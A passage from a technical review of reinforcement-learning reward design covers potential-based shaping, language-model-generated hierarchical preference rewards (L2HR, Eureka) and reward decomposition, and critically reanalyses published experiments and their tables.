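The gap can also be too small to use. A robot arm that moves continuously can usually give up a little speed for slightly smoother motion, so there may be no gap between the best policy and the next best. Where there is a gap, a penalty small enough to stay within it may be too weak for a training algorithm to detect among the random variation between runs.

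### Potentials that depend on actions, time or history

Researchers have extended the method beyond fixed potentials of states, mostly to give agents more useful guidance during training.

When a potential depends on the action as well as the state, the extra reward is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The sum still telescopes, but the remaining term Φ(s₀, a₀) depends on the agent's first action. Training therefore shifts the estimated values of different actions by different amounts. According to Forbes and colleagues, the designer must remove the potential from the learned values to guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged.

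A potential may also change during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the ranking of policies stays the same if the shaping reward subtracts the potential that applied when the agent left a state and adds the one that applies when it arrives at the next. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma warns that an algorithm that reuses stored experience can break the guarantee by combining an old potential for the state the agent left with a newly calculated one for the state it reached. He also cautions that the guarantee may not carry over to the original task if the potential depends on the learner's changing estimates.

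Other extensions start with an arbitrary bonus, usually an intrinsic reward for exploration, and modify it to preserve the best policies. These bonuses often depend on the agent's whole history. The table summarises the extensions' guarantees, as described by Forbes and colleagues and by Bahrpeyma.

| Method | What it does with the bonus | Guarantee | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES) | Fades it to zero before training ends | The final objective is the task reward alone | Enough training time remains after the fade |
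| Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM) | Takes back the accumulated bonus on the last step | Same set of best policies | Runs end, and the bonus does not depend on later actions |
| Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) | Takes back each bonus once, at the same or a later step | Same set of best policies | As for PBIM |
| Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) | Adjusts it when it would change which action is best | Same set of best policies, even if the total bonus depends on the actions | Training settles on stable policies |
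| Potentials over the agent's learning history | Pays differences in a potential of everything observed so far | Approximately optimal task return after enough training | The potential is bounded and increases over training |

Forbes and colleagues tested PIES, PBIM, GRM and ADOPS on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards. The first three did no better than an agent with an unmodified exploration bonus, while ADOPS did better. Forbes and colleagues attribute this partly to the wider range of rewards that ADOPS permits. For example, ADOPS can further reduce the reward for an action that is bad for the task without changing which policy is best.

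This flexibility does not help the user who wants the robot to take a detour. If PBIM converted the ordinary danger-zone penalty, a robot that took eight steps in the zone would lose 40 points on the way and get them back on the last step. PIES would fade the penalty out, and ADOPS would correct it wherever it made the longer route preferable.

### Faster learning, and training runs that fail

Shaping can still change how quickly an agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential as its initial estimate of future reward. The proof covers several standard algorithms, and the equivalence is clearest when the learner stores a separate value for each state and action. A potential close to the true value of each state therefore gives the agent a head start.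 In a grid world where moves succeeded 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the remaining steps as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared several potentials for an agent that crosses a small grid through one opening in a line of lava. The agent sees only part of the map, and stepping into lava ends the run without reward. One potential uses the straight-line distance to the goal, and another uses the shortest path around obstacles. A third lowers the straight-line potential slightly in cells next to lava. They also tested a bonus that, like the one for the bicycle, rewards progress without penalizing retreat. The table shows their results for a view of 7 by 7 cells, with ten training runs per row.

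| Added reward | Average success during training | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early attempts ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 76% | 1 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 45% | 61% | 3 | 53.3% |
| Straight-line potential, lower next to lava | 47% | 64% | 1 | 56.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 84% | 93% | 0 | 28.9% |
| Bonus for progress only | 0% | 0% | 10 | 7.7% |

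The shortest-path potential helped because it guided the agent through the opening. Its advantage over no shaping was barely statistically significant here (p = 0.0499), but clearer with a narrower view (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential is also guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but it made no detectable difference to average success in this task.

The extra deaths early in training come from the rule that terminal states have zero potential. The potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and lava, as a terminal state, also has a potential of 0. Halfway along, a step into lava therefore earns a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. The total shaping reward is the same whether a run ends in lava or at the goal, so lava is never the best choice, but an agent that has not yet learned this may still respond to the immediate reward.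 Lowering the potential next to lava had no detectable effect on learning, although the adjustment was small and ten runs per condition leave much uncertainty.

Some failures remain unexplained. In a version with a wall instead of lava and a view of 5 by 5 cells, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task, while all 10 runs without shaping learned it. The failed agents moved in loops until time ran out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small positive reward that a negative potential gives for each step, like the 0.05 points in the danger zone. They raised the potential by a constant to turn this reward into a penalty, but 2 of 10 new runs still failed.

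A reward that leaves the best policy unchanged does not ensure that a finite training run will reach that policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily by directing exploration to the wrong places. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) question whether preserving the best policy is the right goal. They report that methods that guarantee this often perform worse than training on the designer's heuristic reward alone, and they propose requiring an improvement in task performance instead.

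Shaping can be added to an ordinary preference reward, because the guarantee applies to any starting reward, including a composite one. For the delivery robot, a designer can keep the 5-point penalty for each zone step and add a potential based on the distance to the delivery point along a safe route. The penalty makes the detour worthwhile, and the potential may help the robot find it sooner without changing which route is best.

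## Generating preference rewards from written instructions

Shaping can help a robot learn a detour, but someone still has to write the penalty that makes the detour worthwhile. Qian and colleagues' method, Language to Hierarchical Rewards (L2HR), uses a language model to do this. The model writes several candidate reward functions, and the system trains a policy on each and discards those that fail the task.

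### What the language model receives

The prompt begins with the task and the size of its reward, and adds that the new function does not need to encode the task objective. It then includes excerpts from the environment's code to show the model how the program stores the map, the robot's position and its load. The prompt also lists the available subtasks or moves, describes the user's preference in plain language, and sets some rules for the code. One rule is that the function cannot store anything between calls, so it cannot keep its own record of what the robot did earlier.

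The prompt leaves out both the task reward's code and the score that Qian and colleagues later use to measure whether the robot follows the preference. In the household kitchen, however, the environment excerpt includes constants that look like part of that score. They give 5 points for alternating between object types and a 1-point penalty for being within 1.5 metres of the stool. The best possible alternation score in that kitchen is 15, which matches three alternations at 5 points each. Every prompt for that kitchen contains the same excerpt, so no method gets an unfair advantage, but a real user's preference would not come with suggested values.

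The kitchen prompt also contains advice on the size of the reward. Because alternation was so sensitive to it, Qian and colleagues told the model that a trip can take up to 30 steps. They asked for a bonus that far outweighs the step penalties but stays below the task reward. The function they print gives 8 points for alternating and deducts 2 for failing to. A 30-step trip loses 3 points and a delivery earns 10, so the model followed the advice closely. The researchers had therefore done part of the weighting in the prompt.

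### A separate function for each level

The model writes one function for each level, each from a separate prompt. The high-level function can compare the previous subtask with the next one. In the Rescue World example, it gives 5 points when the robot sets out for the same type of supply it has just delivered. The low-level example is the 5-point danger-zone penalty already described.

The example map has two supplies of each type, so the robot can earn the high-level bonus at most twice in a run, for a total of 10 points, compared with 120 for the four deliveries. If the robot can select a delivery only when it is carrying something, it must also make a delivery before each bonus. These limits make the bonus much safer than the flat kitchen reward described earlier, which a robot might collect by repeating a failed pick-up.

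### The code check and the two thresholds

L2HR then goes through these steps:

1. The language model writes eight candidate functions for the low level.
2. The system discards any candidate that does not compile or that uses variables missing from the prompt.
3. It trains a low-level policy on the subtask reward plus each remaining candidate, and keeps the policies whose total subtask reward exceeds a threshold.
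4. The language model writes eight candidates for the high level, and the system applies the same code check.
5. The system pairs each remaining candidate with one of the low-level policies it kept, and trains a high-level policy on the task reward plus the candidate.
6. It returns all the rewards and policies whose total task reward exceeds a second threshold.

The code check catches invented variables but not faulty logic. In the flat function that Qian and colleagues print for Rescue World, the bonus for repeating a supply type depends on which type the robot delivered last. The state does not include this, so the language model set the value to −1 and added a comment that assumed the last type would be available. No object on the map has type −1, so the robot can never earn the bonus. The code runs and its danger-zone penalty works, but the ordering preference has no effect.

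The thresholds would not catch this mistake either, because they measure only subtask and task rewards. A preference reward function that always returned zero would pass the code check and train the same kind of policy as the task reward alone. L2HR therefore tests whether the robot still does its task but relies on the language model to encode the preference correctly.

### Searching with a fitness score

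*Eureka* (2023), from which Qian and colleagues adapted their prompts, scores candidate reward functions while it searches. A language model writes a batch of reward functions, the system trains a policy on each, and a fitness function rates the trained policies. The system then adds the best reward function to the prompt, with statistics on how its components behaved during training, and the model writes an improved batch.

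*Eureka* matched or exceeded human-written rewards on all its tasks in the robot simulator Isaac and on 15 of 20 tasks in the Dexterity benchmark. Replacing the detailed feedback in the prompt with only the task score values lowered the average normalised score on the Isaac tasks by 28.6%.

This kind of search needs a fitness function that covers everything the user cares about. A measure of task completion usually exists already, but measuring "stay away from the stool when handling eggs" would need much the same code as the preference reward. L2HR avoids this work by generating candidates without a search. Qian and colleagues found that at least one candidate in each batch passed the code check, and they leave iterative refinement for future work.

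If the fitness score covers only the task, the search can settle on a policy that completes the task in the wrong way. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated humanoid that should stand behind a package, stay in contact with it and push it to a goal. With a reward from *Eureka*, the humanoid threw the package instead. L2HR's second threshold has the same weakness, because a thrown package would also count as a completed delivery.

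Researchers had also used language models to guide two-level policies before L2HR. *LGR2* (2024) uses generated rewards to give the high-level policy a stable signal during training, and reports success rates more than 55% higher than strong baselines. It was designed to complete tasks specified in language, whereas L2HR adds preference terms at both levels.

### Why a flat reward struggles with the order of subtasks

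Suppose the Rescue World robot has delivered one food supply and one medical supply. It stands empty-handed at the delivery point, and one supply of each type remains. The user wants it to fetch the same type it delivered last. But the map, the robot's position and its load are the same whether the last delivery was food or medical. A flat reward gives each move the same points in both cases, so it cannot favour the correct choice each time.

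The proof in Qian and colleagues has the same structure. Two sequences of subtasks lead to the same state, and the user wants a different continuation after each. A high-level reward can distinguish the two sequences because it also takes the previous subtask as input.

A flat reward could capture the ordering preference in Rescue World if every run starts with two supplies of each type, as on the example map, although Qian and colleagues conclude that this is impossible even in principle. A robot that obeys the user from the start never reaches the ambiguous state, because it finishes delivering one type before touching the other. The number of supplies of each type it has delivered can also be worked out from the map and the robot's load. A flat reward could therefore penalise the robot for carrying a medical supply when it has delivered one food supply and no medical ones, or for carrying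 a food supply when it has delivered one medical supply and no food. This would penalise every run that switches types too early and no obedient run.

A flat reward still cannot fully express the user's preference in the household kitchen, where the robot should alternate between fetching apples and eggs. It can make the order apple, egg, apple, egg score best, but it cannot make that order and egg, apple, egg, apple the only two best orders. After two deliveries, the sink contains one apple and one egg in either case. If both orders are best, fetching an apple and fetching an egg must be equally good from that state. The order apple, egg, egg, apple would then score just as well, although it breaks the rule.

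Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study such limits in general. A Markov reward depends on the current state and action, and possibly the next state, but not on anything earlier. They consider three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs. For each, they prove that some tasks have no matching Markov reward. They also give efficient algorithms that determine whether a suitable reward exists in a given finite environment and construct one if it does.

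### Adding the last delivery to the state

The designer could instead add the last delivered type to the state as a single variable with three values (none, food or medical). A reward that depends only on the state and the move could then express the preference.

Qian and colleagues do much the same thing when they show mathematically that standard algorithms can train the high-level policy. They define the policy's state as the previous subtask together with the state of the environment, so their high-level reward is a Markov reward on a larger state. The advantage over flat rewards comes from the additional information, which a designer could supply without a hierarchy.

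However, Abel and colleagues note that rewards based on the whole history become hard to learn as the history grows. With two types of supply, there are 2 possible histories after one delivery and 1,024 after ten. Recording only the last delivery avoids this growth but limits what the reward can express. L2HR has the same limit because its high-level function receives only one previous subtask. If a user wanted the robot to take supplies in pairs, two of one type and then two of the other, the function could get information about the earlier deliveries only from the state.

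In Rescue World and the household kitchen, the experiments therefore compare a function that receives the previous subtask with one that does not. Qian and colleagues did not test a flat reward with the last delivery added to the state, which would have separated the effect of the information from the effect of the hierarchy. The closest substitute is the salad game, where the user wants the robot to chop the tomato, then the onion, then the lettuce. A chopped tomato stays visible in the state, so the flat function has the information it needs.

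### How often the robots followed the instructions

Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to write the rewards. For each method and environment, they generated 24 candidates in three batches of 8. The flat method used the same two-level training, where the low level received the flat reward at every step and the high level received the sum of those rewards over each subtask. As a baseline, they trained five policies per environment without a preference reward.

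The table shows how many of the policies that completed the task got the best possible score for subtask order. The counts follow from the published percentages, the limit of 24 candidates, and the report that flat candidates failed more often.

| Environment | Preferred order | No preference reward | Generated flat reward | Generated two-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | Finish one type of supply first | 20% (1 of 5) | 12.50% (1 of 8) | 76.92% (10 of 13) |
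| Household kitchen | Alternate apples and eggs | 0% (0 of 5) | 0% | 87.50% |
| Salad game | Tomato, onion, lettuce | 0% (0 of 5) | 10.00% (1 of 10) | 92.86% (13 of 14) |

The one success with a flat reward in Rescue World was probably luck. Two supplies of each type can arrive in six orders, and two of those orders satisfy the user.

The samples are small. If the candidates were independent, Fisher's exact test would give p ≈ 0.008 for the difference between 10 of 13 and 1 of 8, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But several high-level candidates may have used the same low-level policy, which would make the true uncertainty larger. The household kitchen percentages show only that the number of surviving two-level candidates was a multiple of eight.

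The percentages also exclude every candidate that failed the code check or the task. Of all 24 candidates, 10 two-level rewards (42%) produced the preferred order in Rescue World and 13 (54%) did in the salad game. Only 1 flat reward did so in each game. Two-level rewards therefore still do better without the filter, but the filtered percentages overstate how reliable a single reward generated by L2HR would be.

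It makes sense to leave out failed policies when scoring preferences, because a robot that never picked up a supply would get a perfect safety score. But readers then also need the failure rate. In Rescue World, 13 of 24 two-level candidates and 8 of 24 flat ones remained after exclusions. In the salad game, 14 and 10 remained. Among candidates that passed the code check, task-completion rates for two-level rewards were therefore at least 54% in Rescue World and 58% in the salad game, compared with at least 33% and 42% for flat ones. Qian and colleagues report that two-level rewards had the higher completion rate in all three environments.

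The surviving two-level rewards lowered the task reward about as much as rewards written by experts did. The same subtraction as before gives average task rewards of 78.02 in Rescue World, 27.24 in the household kitchen and 0.69 in the salad game, all within 0.4 points of the experts' averages. L2HR selects policies by their task reward, so these averages don't measure how much a typical generated reward would lower it.

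### Danger zones and the kitchen stool

Flat rewards did much better on the danger-zone preference. Five of the 8 surviving flat policies and 10 of the 13 two-level ones got the best possible score, a difference that could easily be chance. The state includes the robot's load, so a flat reward function can tell when the penalty should apply.

In the household kitchen, the average scores for avoiding the stool while handling eggs were:

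| Reward used in training | Average stool score (0 is best) |
|---|---|
| Task reward alone | −23.38 |
| With generated flat reward | −35.20 |
| With generated two-level reward | −3.75 |
| With expert flat reward | 0.00 |

The surviving flat rewards made the robots worse at avoiding the stool than having no preference reward. They also lowered the combined score for task and preferences, from 12.31 points to 3.27. But the expert's flat reward produced perfect avoidance by keeping the robot away from the stool whatever it was carrying, so the poor avoidance came from the generated code rather than from the limits of flat rewards.

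Qian and colleagues say that the generated flat functions penalised the robot only when it picked up or put down an object. This would explain why the robots did not avoid the stool, but not why they did worse than robots without the penalty. The explanation also does not match the flat function they print, which applies the penalty at every step near the stool until all the eggs are in the sink. If the scorer deducts 1 point per step, as the environment code suggests, the robots spent about 12 more steps near the stool in each run. Faulty ordering bonuses may have changed their routes, but the published results are not detailed enough to confirm this.

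### What the hierarchy adds in the salad game

In the salad game, expert-written flat rewards worked as well as expert-written two-level rewards, and every policy chopped the ingredients in the right order. When GPT-4o wrote the rewards, only 1 of the 10 surviving flat candidates succeeded, compared with 13 of 14 two-level candidates. The flat functions had all the information they needed, so the difference must come from how hard the code is to write.

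The high-level function only has to compare two names. If the previous subtask was "Chop Tomato" and the next is "Chop Onion", the printed example gives 0.5 points. A flat function must infer from a single move and a grid of positions whether the robot is chopping and which ingredient is on the board. The printed flat function appears to get this wrong, because the environment stores the horizontal part of each move first but the code reads the vertical part first. When the robot reaches up to a chopping board, the code checks the cell to its left.

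So the hierarchy helps in practice even when it adds no information, because it lets the language model refer to subtasks instead of coordinates. A designer might get some of the same benefit by adding a variable such as "now chopping: onion" to the state. Newer language models may make fewer coordinate errors than GPT-4o, which would narrow the gap in the salad game. In the other two environments, a better model might find a workaround like the penalty based on delivery counts, but it still could not read a previous subtask that the state does not record.

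Learning to complete the salad may also have been easier than learning a task from scratch. Qian and colleagues started training on the salad task with demonstrations that did not reflect the user's preference. These could have helped policies finish the salad even with a badly written reward.

### Ratings from human viewers

The scores so far come from reward functions written by experts. To check them against people's judgement, Qian and colleagues recruited 40 participants online and kept the 30 who passed attention checks, 15 for Rescue World and 15 for the salad game. The participants read the instructions, watched videos of the robots without knowing which method produced them, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each robot followed the instructions.

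| What participants rated | Flat reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue World, order of deliveries | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue World, overall | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Salad game, order of chopping | 1.70 | 4.47 |

People rated the two methods similarly for avoiding danger zones, as expected from the expert scores. The study therefore supports using the expert scores to measure what people notice.

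Every video in the user study came from a policy that had completed the task, so the study does not show how people would rate L2HR's unfiltered output. Each participant watched three videos per method in Rescue World but only two in the salad game, because in some cases only 2 of 8 flat candidates had produced a policy that finished the salad. Participants judged whether the robot obeyed a given instruction, but they did not choose the instruction or decide whether obeying it was worth a longer route.

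All three environments are simulations in which the reward function can read exact positions and object states. A real robot would have to estimate from its sensors how close it is to a stool or what it is holding, and an error would change the reward. Qian and colleagues call testing in real settings an important next step.

### The cost of filtering after training

L2HR can test whether a reward breaks the task only by training a policy with it. In Rescue World, each low-level policy trains for 2 million steps and each high-level policy for 3 million, so 24 candidates take up to 120 million steps. Nine of the candidates produced a policy with the best possible score on both preferences, or about one per 13 million steps. The number of steps needed rises quickly if good candidates are rarer. If each candidate had a 10% chance of being good, a batch of eight would contain no good candidates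 43% of the time.

The threshold must also be low enough to accept policies that follow the preference. A robot that walks around the stool needs more steps and earns less task reward. In the household kitchen, a typical policy trained on the experts' own rewards averaged 27.61 points and a typical policy that ignored the stool earned 31.59, so a threshold of 30 would have rejected the first and accepted the second. A lower threshold works well there, because a robot that delivers three objects but never the fourth would finish a 500-step run with 30 − 50 = −20 points. When runs are short or the penalty per step is small, a robot that follows the preference and one that leaves the task unfinished may earn similar task rewards, and a threshold on the total cannot separate them. Counting completed deliveries instead would avoid this problem.

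Filtering selects among policies but does not change the reward code. The reward may still give a higher return for leaving the task unfinished, and a policy may pass only because training ended before it learned to do so. The same reward could then produce a policy that fails after a longer training run, or with a different random seed or a new map. A designer can keep using a good policy found this way, but should repeat the test after any retraining.

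Filtering also throws away rewards that are nearly right. Suppose the language model writes a correct danger-zone penalty but makes it so large that the robot stops delivering. Halving the penalty might solve the problem, but L2HR discards the function and gives the language model no feedback on why the function failed.

### Systems that filter and then revise

*Reward Copilot for RL-driven Systems Optimization* (Tandon, Mishra et al., 2024) presents a method for tuning computer infrastructure in which the client writes requirements for the finished system. In each round, a language model writes 10 reward functions, and the method trains a policy on each. Each evaluation of a policy scores 1 if the policy violates no requirement and 0 otherwise. Policies that average above 0.70 pass and are ranked by the client's priorities. The language model then gets the best reward function back to revise,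 with feedback on that function's components.

This filter can test preferences as well as the task, because the client can include either in the requirements. L2HR's thresholds apply only to the subtask and task rewards. But the filter's 0.70 threshold is too lenient for a safety rule, because a policy can pass even if it breaks the rule in more than a quarter of its evaluations.

Tandon and colleagues tested their method on balancing a pole on a moving cart and on choosing four settings for the database Redis. The method achieved task scores comparable to those of *Eureka* and met the requirements more often, which is not surprising because it selected rewards by those requirements and *Eureka* did not. Neither problem involves a sequence of subtasks, so the results do not show whether revision would fix ordering preferences like those in Rescue World.

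The Reward Design Agent from Lee and colleagues revises reward code using video of the trained policies. A vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text, divides the instruction into subtasks and scores each policy from 0 to 1 on every subtask. It also describes what went wrong, for example that the humanoid keeps throwing the package. The system selects the reward with the best average score and uses the description to revise that reward's code.

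Lee and colleagues tested this on 12 tabletop tasks and 4 humanoid tasks. Their policies followed instructions better than those from other methods and had comparable success rates, although *Eureka* succeeded more often on some tasks. The instruction-following scores also came from a vision-language model, based on GPT-4.1. A model that misjudges videos during the search could make similar mistakes in the final evaluation, so human ratings would be stronger evidence.

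## Splitting a preference reward into named components

A faulty reward is easier to fix when the designer knows which part causes the problem. Qian and colleagues ask the language model for code that returns the total preference reward and a dictionary with the value of each named component. The high-level function they print for alternating between apples and eggs in the household kitchen has two components. If the robot sets out for an egg after placing an apple, "alternation_bonus" is 8 and "not_alternate_penalty" is 0. If it sets out for another apple while eggs remain on the table, the bonus is 0 and the penalty is −2.

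The robot trains on the total, and the dictionary is only a record. The kitchen code updates the two on separate lines, so a coding mistake could make them inconsistent. The printed flat function for the salad game avoids this risk by adding up the dictionary's entries to get the total.

### Comparing components by the difference they make

The robot earns the task reward of 10 points whether it delivers an egg or an apple next, so that reward doesn't affect which one it fetches. Both kitchen components are smaller than the task reward, but the preference reward gives 8 points for the egg and −2 for the apple, a difference of 10. At the prompt's penalty of 0.1 points per step, the egg would have to take 100 steps longer than the apple to cancel that difference.

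Over a whole run with two apples and two eggs, the printed function gives these totals:

| Order of deliveries | Reward for deliveries | Alternation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, egg, apple, egg | 40 | 24 |
| Apple, egg, egg, apple | 40 | 14 |
| Apple, apple, egg, egg | 40 | 6 |

Raising the reward per delivery from 10 points to 100 would not change the differences in total reward between these orders. The increase would matter only when the robot could gain by leaving an object undelivered. The designer therefore learns little from the size of a component without specifying which behaviours to compare.

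### Adding up component values

Many choices have consequences that arrive later, so designers need to compare expected returns as well as immediate rewards. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of components, the Q-value is the same weighted sum of component Q-values:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + wₙQₙ(s, a)

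*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) proves this from the rule that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Each component can be a complicated function of the state, but the components must be added together. The Ant rewards that multiply forward speed by a heading score do not split this way.

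Suppose the delivery robot is at a fork on its last delivery. The left route takes 4 steps, 2 of them in a danger zone, and the right route takes 10 safe steps. With a penalty of 5 points per zone step and no discounting, the Q-values are:

| Component | Left | Right | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Step cost | −4 | −10 | −6 |
| Danger-zone penalty | −10 | 0 | +10 |
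| Total | 16 | 20 | +4 |

The danger-zone penalty determines the choice because its 10-point difference outweighs the 6 points for extra steps. The delivery component is the largest, but it does not affect the choice.

### Why separately trained values can mislead

The component values add up to the correct total value only if they all describe the same policy. Training each component separately can break this condition, because each value may then be based on different future actions.

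Suppose road A leads to the delivery point in 5 safe steps. Road B leads to a second junction, where one branch makes the whole trip 4 steps, with 2 in a danger zone, and the other makes it 10 safe steps. After road B, the short branch is best for the step cost alone, while the safe branch is best for the danger-zone penalty alone.

| Component | Road A | Road B, components trained separately | Road B, best actual result |
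|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Step cost | −5 | −4 | −10 |
| Danger-zone penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 26 | 20 |

The robot chooses road B because the separate values add up to 26, but no route on that road is both short and safe. It earns 5 fewer points than it would on road A. Researchers call this error the illusion of control.

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) gives each reward component its own learner, which estimates a value for every available action. A central arbitrator adds the learners' values for each action and takes the action with the highest sum. If each learner uses Sarsa, an algorithm that updates values according to the action the whole agent takes next, the agent reaches the best joint policy. The joint behaviour is worse if each learner updates its values as if the agent will next take the action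 that is best for that learner's component alone. The paper illustrates these results in two domains that require coordination. In some cases, a learner can ignore parts of the state, which makes its values simpler to learn.

Van Seijen and colleagues proposed the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) in 2017 to make learning more efficient. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes HRA as training a separate Q-function for each reward component and choosing actions using their sum. The Q-functions can share the lower layers of one neural network. But each Q-function learns as if its component were the only reward, so the sum is reliable only when the same policy is best for every component.

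Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, compare both approaches with a third in their 2019 paper. After each step, all three methods move a component's value towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is that component's reward, s′ is the new state and a′ is the assumed next action. They differ in their choice of a′:

| Method | Assumed next action a′ | Future that the values describe |
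|---|---|---|
| Q-decomposition with Sarsa | The one the agent takes | The training policy, including random exploration |
| HRA | The best for that component alone | A different policy for each component |
| Decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ) | The one with the highest total over all components | The best joint policy |

Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that drQ reaches the best joint policy and the correct component values when the learner stores a separate value for every state and action and tries every action in every state often enough. The proof does not cover neural networks, so they tested drQ with neural networks in experiments.

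One experiment uses Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and two treasures. A cliff costs 10 points, gold gives 10, and the larger treasure gives 15 and ends the run. Over five training runs, the neural versions of drQ and Sarsa learned the best policy, and their component values closely matched the exact ones. The HRA agent instead got stuck in the cell directly below the treasure, where it repeatedly moved right into a wall until time ran out. Its gold value was based on still being able to collect gold later, and its treasure value on taking the treasure later. Taking the treasure would have ended the run and lost the expected gold, so staying appeared better.

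HRA also performed badly in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. The other two methods landed consistently, but the HRA agent let the craft crash because the values for the fuel, speed and tilt penalties all favoured a quick end to the run. The way an agent learns preference components can therefore make it fail the task, even when the composite reward is higher for finishing.

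*A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) applies the joint update to a robot that selects points in camera images. A separate map for each component gives every pixel a value, and the robot chooses the pixel with the highest total across the maps.

*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a low-priority component can override a high-priority one if its rewards are large enough. Correct component values therefore do not ensure that the task takes priority.

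### Explaining a choice through reward differences

Juozapaitis and colleagues also use component values to explain why an agent prefers one action to another. Their reward-difference explanation subtracts one action's component values from the other's, as in the last column of the fork example. If there are many components, a minimal sufficient explanation lists the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. At the fork, the danger-zone penalty is sufficient, because its 10-point advantage exceeds the 6-point disadvantage in steps. The method also lists the disadvantages that make each of those advantages necessary, in this case the step cost.

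In Lunar Lander, the explanations showed that extra rewards meant to guide learning almost entirely controlled the trained agents' decisions. Near the landing pad, where Juozapaitis and colleagues expected the crash penalty to matter most, the rewards for speed and distance to the pad dominated. A potential-based reward with a terminal potential of zero would have contributed the same value to every action. So either these extra rewards can change which policy is best, or the agents had learned their values inaccurately.

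Component values can also reveal learning errors that might not show in the total. The HRA agent predicted large positive returns for components that could only be negative, such as the speed penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced the error to small positive values that the optimiser produced early in training and that later updates amplified.

### Measuring influence during training

MacGlashan and colleagues extended decomposition to actions that vary continuously, such as motor forces. They modified soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for such tasks, to give its value network one output per component. The simplest version performed significantly worse than the original algorithm across eight simulated environments. Two corrections raised the combined score slightly above the original algorithm's. One takes all component estimates from whichever of two networks predicts the lower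 total, and the other balances conflicting updates between components. Adding named components can therefore make training harder even when the reward stays the same.

MacGlashan and colleagues' influence metric estimates how much each component affects a decision. It measures how removing the component would change one small update to the action. Comparing the actions of the best policies with and without the component would be ideal, but that would require retraining for every component. A component with a large value has little influence if the value is nearly the same for every action, like the delivery at the fork.

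Because the total is a sum, removing a component changes the update by that component's weighted gradient, where the gradient is how steeply the component's value changes with the action. The metric therefore takes little computation, but it does not establish that the agent would behave differently after retraining. Two components with large weighted gradients in opposite directions both receive high scores.

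MacGlashan and colleagues used the metric to identify a penalty that was holding back a simulated two-legged robot. The robot must walk over obstacles, and early in training its random movements make it fall far more often than they move it forward. At this stage, the falling penalty had much more influence than forward progress, and the agent could settle into standing still. The researchers reduced the penalty's weight to 0.01 and gradually raised it back to its original value of 1. Over ten trials, this significantly increased forward progress during the first 200,000 updates. The agent eventually learned to walk with the constant penalty too, so the original objective was sound.

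A reward component can have little influence on average and still matter occasionally. In one recorded run, forward progress dominated except at two points, including one where the robot was in danger of falling into a pit. So a low average influence would not justify removing the falling penalty.

### Components learned from people

Some preferences are easier to recognise than to write as code. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, 2023) describes a method for adjusting qualities such as how softly a robot moves or how long its steps are. Engineers provide clips that people have ordered by the strength of each attribute, and a neural network learns a reward function with an adjustable setting for each attribute. A user then watches the robot, asks for more or less of an attribute, and repeats this until satisfied.

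Guan reports tests on four tasks with nine attributes. Users got the behaviour they wanted after giving feedback about ten times, less than a tenth as often as they needed to with a method based on choosing between two clips. This count excludes the engineers' labels, but later users can reuse the learned attributes.

The same network also learns how to perform the task, for example how to walk naturally. The designer therefore can't tell from its output whether a request for softer movement has reduced task performance, and needs a separate measure of success. A learned attribute may also include other qualities. If the soft movements in the training clips were usually slow, the network could learn to reward slowness.

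Designers of language-model rewards also score several attributes separately. A multi-attribute reward model predicts a score for each quality of a response, such as accuracy or politeness. A rubric lists criteria that a person or another language model marks one by one. A weighted sum of either set of scores can serve as a composite reward. Separate scores are easier to inspect than an overall rating, but a person or model still has to judge each criterion correctly.

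### Overlapping components and misleading labels

A rubric can count the same quality several times, so that style criteria worth less than correctness individually outweigh it together. Suppose a correct answer earns 2 points, and an answer earns 1 point each for being concise, avoiding repetition and containing no filler. A one-line wrong answer may earn 3 points, while a long correct answer that fails all three style criteria earns 2.

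Style criteria tend to rise and fall together, so they have more effect on the ranking of responses than their individual weights suggest. If three scores each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7, when the scores are uncorrelated, and 3 when they always agree. A designer can merge correlated components or cap their combined weight. Rescaling each score separately, as some training methods do, does not remove the overlap.

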